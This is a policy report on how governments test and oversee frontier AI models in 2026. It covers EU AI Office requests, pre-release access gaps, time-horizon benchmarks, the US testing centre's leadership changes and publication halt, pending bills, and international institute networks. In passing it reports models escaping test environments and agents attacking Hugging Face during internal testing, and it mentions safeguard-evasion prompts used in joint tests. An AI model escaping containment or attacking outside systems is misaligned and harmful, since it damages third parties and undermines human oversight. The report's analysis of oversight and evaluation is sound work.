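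In the safety requests, the Commission also asked about protection from physical, human and AI-related threats. Companies must answer even if they have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. This matters for Meta, which had not signed by the end of July, Soares reported.

A request is only a preliminary step, and the Commission had not accused the recipients of breaking the law. The companies replied, and on 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. The Office asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

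Developers must report serious incidents at once, and Virkkunen said that these companies had done so. But she had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In those cases, a legal duty to answer will not produce the missing facts, so the Office would need records of what the agents did, or tests of its own.

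Virkkunen said the Commission could open investigations next. Article 92 would let it check a company's account against the model itself, but the August and November requests were reportedly only for information.

### Models that are not yet on the market

The EU's powers are weakest before a model is released. They apply to "general-purpose AI models", and the Act's definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as the Future of Life Institute quotes it. On a strict reading, a model that exists only inside a company is not yet a general-purpose AI model in law, so Article 92 does not let the Office test it.

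This exception lets researchers experiment without filling in forms for every prototype. It made more sense when an unreleased model could do little harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a model can now damage other companies' systems before it is released.

The gap is probably narrower than it looks. The exception covers a model only until its release, so a developer can't easily use it for a model that is already on sale but is also used in internal tests. Before requesting access to a released model, the Office can also ask the company how it tested the model internally. The November questions suggest that the Commission thinks it can examine at least some incidents during testing.

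The Commission can order a company not to put a model on the market while an urgent case is pending, if it has initial evidence that the company has broken the law and that there is a risk of serious damage. But lawyers could argue about whether the company had any legal duties for a model that has never left the laboratory.

Voluntary arrangements in Britain and the United States are designed to give the government access to models in the weeks before release, when a developer can still change its plans, but neither government can require it. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would make early access a legal duty, but it would not cover a model that a company uses only internally unless the regulations counted internal use as deployment.

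### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to place independent evaluators inside their companies, which could help with this gap. An evaluator present during development can see models that the public may never get and how staff respond to warnings. A fixed test before release covers a much shorter period. An evaluator who stays for months can also notice whether a company keeps the safeguards it described in an earlier report.

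The White House accord that six companies signed later that month is less specific. A company could meet its commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator without giving anyone employee-level access to its most capable model. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that broke its commitment by dismissing its auditor would not be breaking the law.

The EU's rules allow the AI Office the same access to a model as the developer's employees, so in principle it can see as much of the model as an embedded evaluator can. However, different parties can withdraw the AI Office's access and the evaluator's.

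| Arrangement | When the evaluator sees the model | Who can refuse or end the access | What a refusal costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's voluntary agreements | Often before release | The developer | Reputation, and perhaps stricter laws later |
| US order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days, before other trusted partners | The developer | The same |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill (not law) | Before release and before major updates | Nobody, though the government's time can run out | The right to deploy the model |
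| EU Article 92 | Mainly after release | The Commission | A fine, and possibly limits on selling the model |
| Embedded evaluators | During development | The developer | Reputation |

Evaluators who know that a company can end their access may soften their criticism to keep it. They may also publish a serious warning quickly while they still can. It would help if companies agreed in advance on a minimum period of access and the reasons for ending it early. An evaluator whose access ended could then at least tell the public whether the company had kept to those terms.

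### When the tests are too short

Access to a model is less useful if the tests are too easy. Evaluators often describe a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. They measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model takes. METR reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time, while UK AISI's cyber benchmark uses a success rate of 80%.

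In simplified form, the method fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*]

Here *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*. To find *h*, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. If the model completes nearly all the tasks, many values of *h* fit the results almost equally well.

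METR has 228 tasks, but only five of them would take a person 16 hours or more. If a model completed four of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from about 28% to 99%, counting each task as one observation. Repeating the same five tasks would help little, because the main uncertainty is whether they are typical of long tasks. METR can therefore show that a model has reached the top of the range its tests cover, but can't say with much confidence how far beyond that the model could go.

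UK AISI had the same difficulty in the spring of 2026, when the longest task in its cyber benchmark was 12 hours long. It limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to keep its results comparable with older ones. According to ITPro, when it removed the limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a time horizon. The published figures therefore understate what an attacker could do with more tokens.

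The newer Zero Energy test is harder than a short, self-contained task, but it already has a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores, so the test can't show which is better. The length of their runs also can't be compared directly with the length of the 12-hour task, because the 12 hours are a person's working time, not a model's.

A failure on a test can be as hard to interpret as a success. UK AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. Its benchmark also covers only some of the abilities a real attack would require. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an attacker for 12 hours.

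### What longer tests would require

Evaluators first need people whose performance sets the scale for measuring models. If an evaluator wants 20 tasks that each take a working week, and asks three experts to attempt each one, it needs 60 weeks of skilled work before it tests any model. The real figure would be higher because some experts will give up or take a wrong approach. The experts also have to be good at the work, so the evaluator must hire from the small group that companies and institutes already compete for.

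Long tasks are also harder to mark. A short hacking exercise may end with a password that is either right or wrong, whereas a month's research can produce several acceptable answers or a partly useful one. Evaluators can divide the work into milestones, but a model may reach the goal by a route that skips some of them. Expert judges can handle such cases, though they take longer and disagree more.

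A test environment has to be realistic enough to be difficult and closed enough to be safe. A cyber test, for example, could use a large simulated company with defenders who react to the intruder. More realistic tools and connections also give a model more ways to get out, which is the problem that led UK AISI to pause testing. A run that lasts a week also needs supervision throughout.

Finally, test builders have to work quickly. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, models will catch up with tasks four times as long as the old ones in about nine months. Taking six months to build the new tasks would use up most of that time. Publishing them would make them obsolete even sooner, since developers could train on them, but keeping them secret makes it harder for other researchers to check their quality.

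Evaluators can avoid some of this work by using tasks that companies already have. An embedded evaluator could watch a model work for weeks on a real engineering project and record where staff had to step in. But the evaluator could not easily repeat the test with another company's model, and the developer might refuse to let anyone publish the details.

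## Legal footing, leadership and the freedom to publish

An institute that has tested a model well may still need permission to publish the result, and a director secure enough in the job to press for it. In 2026 the US centre lost two directors within about three months, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress have proposed establishing the centre in law, but the bill that has made the most progress would leave most decisions about leadership and publishing with the officials who make them now.

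### The US centre in 2025 and 2026

No statute establishes the US centre, so the commerce secretary could change its name and mission in June 2025 without asking Congress. Much of its work continued. In autumn 2025, for example, it published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with leading American ones. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who has led the effort to codify the centre, told a hearing in January 2026 that it had kept "many of the same functions" under both administrations, MeriTalk reported. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported codification at the same hearing but wanted the centre to focus on standards.

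The more serious disruption began in April 2026, when the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. News accounts agree that the White House forced him out, but the reason is less certain. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted when it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Unnamed officials similarly cited the administration's feud with Anthropic in a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns.

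On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre new models before releasing them. By 11 May the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to a Reuters check reported in CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department gave no explanation. The Journal's unnamed sources said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. The agreements may have stayed in force, since the same sources said in June that the centre was still evaluating models internally.

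President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The following week, the Journal, again citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. In the statement the Journal quoted, a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied this and said the whole administration was "working closely together". The claim has some outside support, because the Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

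The halt had at least one exception. On 23 July the centre and UK AISI jointly published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model. It included results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The halt may have covered only American models, but one exception isn't enough to establish that.

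Fall had resigned a few days earlier, after three months. Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson, confirmed that NIST director Arvind Raman would lead the centre for the time being (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). An official whom Bennet does not name said Fall's appointment was interim from the start. If so, there were only a few days that year when the centre had a director who expected to stay. Raman was already considering candidates for the permanent job in July, but the post was still empty in November.

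In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, so the centre has no obvious representative in the group.

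On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim rests on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) is a copy of the same article, so it does not confirm the claim independently. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

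The centre still formally answers to the director of NIST and the commerce secretary. An informal arrangement leaves few documents for Congress or a court to examine, so it is hard to find out who approved or stopped a particular report.

### The dispute over White House control

Supporters of closer ties told the Associated Press that such ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a reasonable argument. Transformer reported that officials close to the president decided among themselves to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos, and that the centre's tests had little influence on the decision. Nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the centre, so direct contact with the White House might help its findings reach the people who decide.

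Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have also pushed for the government to give security more weight when it evaluates models. Security agencies know about threats that a civilian tester may never see. Secrecy can also be justified, because foreign spies could use a detailed report on a model's ability to break into networks to decide which model is worth stealing.

The critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected to treating model safety mainly as a national security issue. He thinks this encourages secrecy and distracts from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

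None of these accounts gives an example of officials altering a finding. There is better evidence that they withheld findings, though the account of an order to do so relies on unnamed sources. The White House's cyber office also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement in September that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the office's letter.

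The security argument is strongest for American models whose weights are secret. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so attackers could test it for themselves and defenders gained more from a public warning. Even for closed models, a tester can publish its main findings without the details that would help an attacker, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy.

OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, which fits less easily with the fear that the White House would silence the centre to please industry. Analysts told the Journal that security officials could delay releases, so companies may prefer a civilian tester that has no power over them. OpenAI's support therefore shows that developers find the centre useful, but it is poor evidence that the centre is independent of them.

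Rivalry between officials may explain part of the halt. Some in the administration were upset with Cairncross because they thought the June order gave work the centre was already doing to a new group. On this account, officials stopped the reports partly to settle who would control testing, and the centre could start publishing again once they had decided.

### What H.R. 9363 would change

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would codify the centre within NIST. Members introduced it in the House on 18 June, and the Science Committee advanced it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The details below come from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a full replacement text dated 22 June.

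The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20m a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Authorisation sets a limit but provides no money, so Congress would still have to approve the funding each year. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

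Codification would make it harder for a president or commerce secretary to abolish the centre or replace it with a new body. Transformer expects the added stability to help recruitment. The bill would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal pay scales. The bill would do much less about the events of 2026.

| What happened in 2026 | What H.R. 9363 would have changed |
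|---|---|
| The White House removed a director after four days | Nothing: the director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| The department deleted its announcement of testing agreements | Little: the director would have to offer voluntary agreements, but not announce them |
| Officials reportedly stopped the publication of assessments | The law would leave the choice to the director, who could still decide not to publish |
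| The centre had no permanent head after July | Little: the secretary would have three months to appoint a director after the bill became law, but no deadline for later vacancies |
| Staff reportedly received a request to report to the White House | The director would gain a formal route to the White House, but informal ones would remain legal |

The clause on publication is a modest improvement. At present, no law specifies who decides whether an assessment is published. Under the bill, the director could publish one "as the Director determines appropriate", normally after NIST's internal review. An official who wanted to stop a report would have to persuade or remove the director. But removing a director is easy, as Burns's case showed, so the clause would offer little protection on its own.

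Other clauses could make it harder to turn a finding into policy. The centre could not publish information from a company without that company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. It is unclear whether these limits cover the centre's own test results. A developer might argue that a result depends on access it provided and so counts as its information. If a court agreed, the company could veto publication, and governments could not use a finding that its model was dangerous to regulate the company's related activities.

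The bill would also give the centre no regulatory or enforcement powers. These limits have a purpose, because companies may share models more readily with a body that can't punish them. The bill would therefore protect the centre's access to models but leave it with somewhat less authority and freedom to publish.

The whole section on the centre would expire five years after becoming law. If the bill became law in December 2026, the section would lapse in December 2031, early in the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. The commerce secretary could presumably keep the centre open without a statute, as is the case now. But Congress would have to renew the law to preserve the special pay rules and the director's formal role in White House discussions.

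The bill also allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study moving the centre out of NIST, either to another agency within the Commerce Department or as a new agency there. According to Transformer's two sources, some lawmakers have privately considered moving it to a different department, such as Energy, War or State, because they worried that Commerce's main job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security resources and supercomputers, but a move there would not by itself stop the White House from removing the centre's director.

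### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a more ambitious plan on 4 June, two days after the president signed his executive order. Their draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would write the centre into law and authorise $100m a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the centre's present appropriation and slightly more than UK AISI's current budget.

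The draft would also give the centre a role close to that of a regulator. Large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500m in annual revenue, would have to hire an independent verification organisation to audit them, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The centre would license these organisations, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Licensing would give the centre some authority that did not depend on the companies' consent, but it would also make control of the centre more valuable. A White House that could replace the director at will might press the centre to refuse a licence to a critical auditor or grant one to a lenient auditor. In Fukuyama's terms, the draft would increase the centre's capacity and power without necessarily increasing its autonomy.

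The most controversial part of the draft would block states from regulating how developers build frontier models. The block would last three years unless Congress renewed it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Transformer reported that most Democrats thought the provision was too broad, which made the draft unlikely to pass as a single bill.

### After the November elections

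Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills. Those assigned to the House Science Committee cleared it over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December.

The rules for the largest developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). King, who supports the bill and works at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that its independent verifiers would judge whether a company's safety plan was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk.

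The Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might continue without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than it. It would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

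Neither H.R. 9363 nor the FRONTIER Act appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The next versions could be stricter, but the Democrats would need either the president's signature or many Republican votes to enact them. They hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes about 290 and 67 votes if every member votes.

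Codification may still be one of the easier changes to agree on, because Kratsios has supported it for the administration and H.R. 9363 has sponsors from both parties. The White House would probably object more to a rule that protected the director or required publication, since that would limit what officials can do now.

The new majorities can ask about the unpublished assessments without passing a law, because congressional committees can demand documents and question officials under oath. Incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's links with industry. The administration could resist by claiming that the assessments are classified or confidential.

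### UK AISI and the EU AI Office

UK AISI has no more basis in statute than the US centre, and ministers were likewise able to change its name and mission in 2025 without legislation. Yet it has continued to publish, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it although a Conservative government had created it.

The institute has also had close ties to political leaders and security agencies. Its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Such ties therefore don't have to stop an institute from publishing.

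These ties may even help. Transformer credits UK AISI with more influence across government than its American counterpart, including on regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. It also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. But companies choose what to include in these documents, and the US centre may have found problems that remain secret.

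The British arrangement depends on ministers continuing to want an active institute. A prime minister who disliked its findings could appoint a different adviser and ask the department to publish less, and no statute about the institute would prevent this. The Tony Blair Institute's proposal to make UK AISI independent would reduce this risk. But it could weaken the informal access that has made UK AISI influential, so an independent institute would still need a route to the prime minister.

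The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis of the three, because only the EU's legislators can take away the powers it uses under the AI Act. But the Office is part of the Commission and has no legal guarantee of independence, whereas EU law requires national data-protection authorities to act with complete independence. The commissioners are responsible for trade and economic growth as well as AI, and many of the companies they regulate are American. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The US centre's official mission includes opposing such rules.

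Trade pressure could affect the Office without any change to the law. The commissioners could delay an investigation or settle for a small fine, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was politics, weak evidence or the staff shortage. The pressure did not stop the Office from questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in November, but deciding to fine one of them would be a harder test of whether it can resist.

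### Statute, term, publication and money

Codification provides only one of four protections, though people debating how to strengthen these bodies often treat it as a complete solution. None of the three bodies has all four protections.

| Protection | US centre now | US centre under H.R. 9363 | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | No | Yes, for five years | No | Yes |
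| Head with a fixed term | No | No | No | No |
| Right to publish | No | At the director's discretion | No | No, the Commission decides |
| Multi-year money | No | Authorised, but voted yearly | Yes, though ministers can change it | Partly, since new posts depend on the yearly budget |

A statute mainly protects a body from abolition, but in 2026 the US centre's main problem was that it had been "sidelined", as Transformer put it, not that it was under threat. A statute can also give an institution powers over companies, as in the EU, but H.R. 9363 would not do so.

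Multi-year funding lets managers offer longer contracts and build test systems that take time to become useful. It also makes a government less able to punish an unwelcome report by cutting the next budget. There is little sign that the US centre was punished in this way, as its appropriation stayed the same.

A fixed term would help a director resist pressure, especially if it ran past the next election. It would also need a rule about dismissal, since presidents can fire even FBI directors, who have ten-year terms. A law could allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, or at least require the government to give Congress its reasons. However, replacing a director who turned out to be bad at the job would then take longer.

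The right to publish would have mattered most directly in June 2026. Other American safety agencies offer a model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars and publishes the results. A similar rule for AI could require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment within a set period, with exceptions for classified information and trade secrets. Officials who used an exception could be required to explain it to a congressional committee and publish the number of reports withheld, so that the public would know an assessment existed even if it could not read it.

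## Other countries and the links between national institutes

Governments that can't test every frontier model themselves depend partly on what Britain and the United States publish, so the halt at the US centre in June 2026 affected them too. Many have set up their own national body, and ten members now develop common test methods through an international network. The network has run three joint tests but has no power over companies. Finland and Norway want a stronger international institution, which the United States opposes.

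### National bodies in eight countries

| Country | Body and starting date | Host | Money or staff announced | Main work | Model testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | Evaluation guides and standards | Has led joint tests |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50m for the whole centre (2022) | Testing complete AI systems and several languages | Has led joint tests |
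| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | About 30 staff planned | Evaluation and safety research | Joint tests |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Federal industry department | C$50m over five years | Research, AI-generated content, disclosure of test results | Joint tests |
| France | INESIA, January 2025 | Two government offices steer existing bodies | Unclear | Evaluation and security | Joint tests |
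| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, working through universities | Unclear | Research suited to Indian languages and conditions | Outside the joint tests |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | A$29.9m | Advice to government, testing, AI-generated content | Joint tests, before the institute existed |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | A group of universities, laboratories and think tanks | Unclear | Research and international exchange | Some members run their own tests |

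The budgets are small compared with the UK's. Canada's C$50m works out at C$10m a year, less than the US centre receives and under a tenth of UK AISI's budget. Singapore's S$50m also paid for work on privacy and other kinds of digital trust, so it overstates the country's spending on AI safety.

Taking part in a joint test shows that a body can run shared tests on an available model, but not that developers give it their unreleased models, as OpenAI has done with UK AISI. A national body also doesn't have to be a single institute. France's INESIA coordinates existing organisations, including Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national testing laboratory. This saves the cost of a new agency, but INESIA's staff may also have to answer to other employers.

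### What a country without a frontier developer can do

Of these eight countries, only China has a company at or near the frontier. An American developer has little commercial reason to give each of them early access, and most of the governments could not afford a testing programme as large as Britain's. They can specialise, share the work of testing, or rely on other countries' results.

Languages are an obvious speciality for national institutes. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Kiswahili, and an institute in London would have to find native speakers to check. Countries can also specialise in how people use AI. Singapore's institute has written about how to test complete systems instead of models alone, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A bank's chatbot, for instance, combines a model with instructions,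 filters and customer records, and a fault in any of these could expose someone's account even if the model had passed its tests.

INESIA has published advice on testing with limited resources, which UK AISI has also summarised. INESIA recommends that evaluators first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these reveal something worth pursuing. This is sensible for a small institute, because an expensive test is wasted if the government would do the same thing whatever the result.

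If ten institutes divided the 60 weeks of skilled work that 20 week-long tasks require, each would need to do only six weeks. But they would have to agree on what a good task is, and secret tasks are harder to protect when ten governments hold copies.

Relying on other countries' results is the cheapest option, but it is risky because those results may not be published, as happened with the American assessments. Even the EU, with its large market, had to wait for someone else's findings on Mythos. A government that relies on others' results still needs a few specialists who can tell whether a test applies to its own hospitals or power grid.

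Testing local systems in local languages is probably the best use of most small institutes' staff, because UK AISI is unlikely to do it for them. Building another hard cyber test like Zero Energy would cost much more and might only confirm what Britain had already found.

### Africa and Latin America

Kenya is the network's only African member, and no member is from Latin America. Kenya wasn't among the countries first expected to join. Italy and Germany had signed the network's founding statement in Seoul, but in September 2024 the American government announced that Kenya would take the last place available at that stage, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

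Membership of the network doesn't require a dedicated institute. The joint tests include "government mandated offices" as well as safety institutes, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya took part in the second and third tests, but it isn't on the department's list of those present when the network's directors met in July 2025.

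One absence proves little, though travel and staff time are a bigger burden for a member with few specialists. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggested a joint fund that could pay for a secretariat and help poorer members join working groups. Such a fund would probably do more for Kenya's influence than membership alone, since Kenya can't always afford to attend meetings.

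Several other governments in the two regions have bodies that do related work. Nigeria has a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, and Chile's publicly supported AI centre, CENIA, has led the development of Latam-GPT, a language model for the region. Both are mainly research centres and don't specialise in testing frontier models. Brazil's data-protection authority can give companies orders, which most safety institutes can't do. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and lifted the ban the following month after Meta agreed to changes.

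### How the international network works

The United States was the network's first chair. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the early priorities were the risks of AI-generated content, tests of foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses) and risk assessment. CSIS pointed out that the founding statement set no specific goals and only listed things that members "may" do, such as sharing information or developing evaluations together.

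In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. India and China have national bodies but are not members. The British announcement did not mention a common budget or any authority for the coordinator over other members.

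The new name fits a narrower purpose. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to measure a model, which may have helped keep the United States in the network. After San Diego, the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions about automated tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presented the list to American readers.

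In the summer of 2026 the network (NAAIMES) met in Seoul and completed its first formal guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers tests in which software, often another language model, marks the answers, and it advises evaluators to compare a sample of those marks with human judgements. It also recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way. The instructions given to the models may differ if the aim is to find the best each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

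The guidance leaves out many of the tests that matter most for frontier risks, including attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people to do something harmful, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also does not cover how to interpret results or how to test AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, although many of its recommendations apply to agents too. Zero Energy was a test of agents, so two institutes could follow the guidance fully and still run such a test in very different ways. Members intend to work on agents next.

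Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of their tests, but should withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test. The US centre's unpublished assessments would be easier to defend under this rule if the centre had at least released their methods and main conclusions.

### The three joint tests

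The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first testing exercise in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls it a "proof-of-concept". The testers examined the academic knowledge of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, along with its tendency to invent answers and its ability in several languages. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the scores. This is a serious problem for a network whose members want to use each other's results, because two governments that get different scores have to know whether the model or the test has changed.

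The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round the safeguards.

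The effectiveness of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of automatic marking also varied, so human reviewers sometimes disagreed with it. Literal translations could miss a local meaning. For example, a prompt about fraud might refer to a bank document that doesn't exist in another country, and a refusal would then be weak evidence of how the model would treat a realistic request. The exercise let smaller members contribute something that the largest institutes could not easily provide.

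In July 2025 the network published its third exercise, on agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes tests of whether agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose a cyber threat. The institutes used open and closed models and took tasks from public benchmarks. They were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking models, so the results are a poor guide to which model was safest.

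Agents are especially difficult to test repeatably, because an early choice can send one run down a different path from the next. The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the agent is allowed. If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Two institutes could therefore correctly report 30% and 66% for the same agent.

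Only three of the nine members that took part in the exercise ran the cybersecurity tests, including the EU AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This suggests that relatively few institutes could run difficult cyber tests at the time, though some may have chosen other subjects instead.

The United States led the first exercise but does not appear among the participants in the second or third. It did attend the directors' meeting in July 2025, so American officials stayed in the discussions about method while other members did more of the shared testing.

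### Two scientific assessments

Governments also receive summaries of existing research, such as the International AI Safety Report, which began with the Bletchley summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. UK AISI provides the secretariat. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the UN, nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers decide what to include, so a government can object to a finding but cannot remove it.

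The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. The Assembly approved the first group in February 2026, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may have the same nationality. The panel produces a yearly summary for policymakers but may not prescribe policies. Governments thus have more influence over who writes the report than over its wording. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line.

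The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, recommended both a broad UN report that would take several years and involve governments closely, and a separate yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. It feared that a purely scientific process at the UN could weaken what was said about those risks without gaining the political support that governments' involvement brings. The UN's panel reports every year and relies on independent scientists, so it is closer to the model Carnegie warned about.

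There is some evidence that the UN report reached policymakers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) says the report informed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought the UN's 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026. Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that in September Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the panel's first single-subject brief and invited outside experts, including those from safety institutes and AI companies, to contribute.

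However, research can reach a meeting without changing a decision. The OECD lists which of its own work the panel cited in its preliminary report, which shows that one international body read another's research. Finland and Norway's call for new controls, published the same September, refers to warnings from "leading scientists and executives" but names neither assessment, though its drafters may have read them.

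### The Finnish-Norwegian proposal

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in New York. The signatories want mandatory tests before deployment, and they want companies to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to each other. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds.

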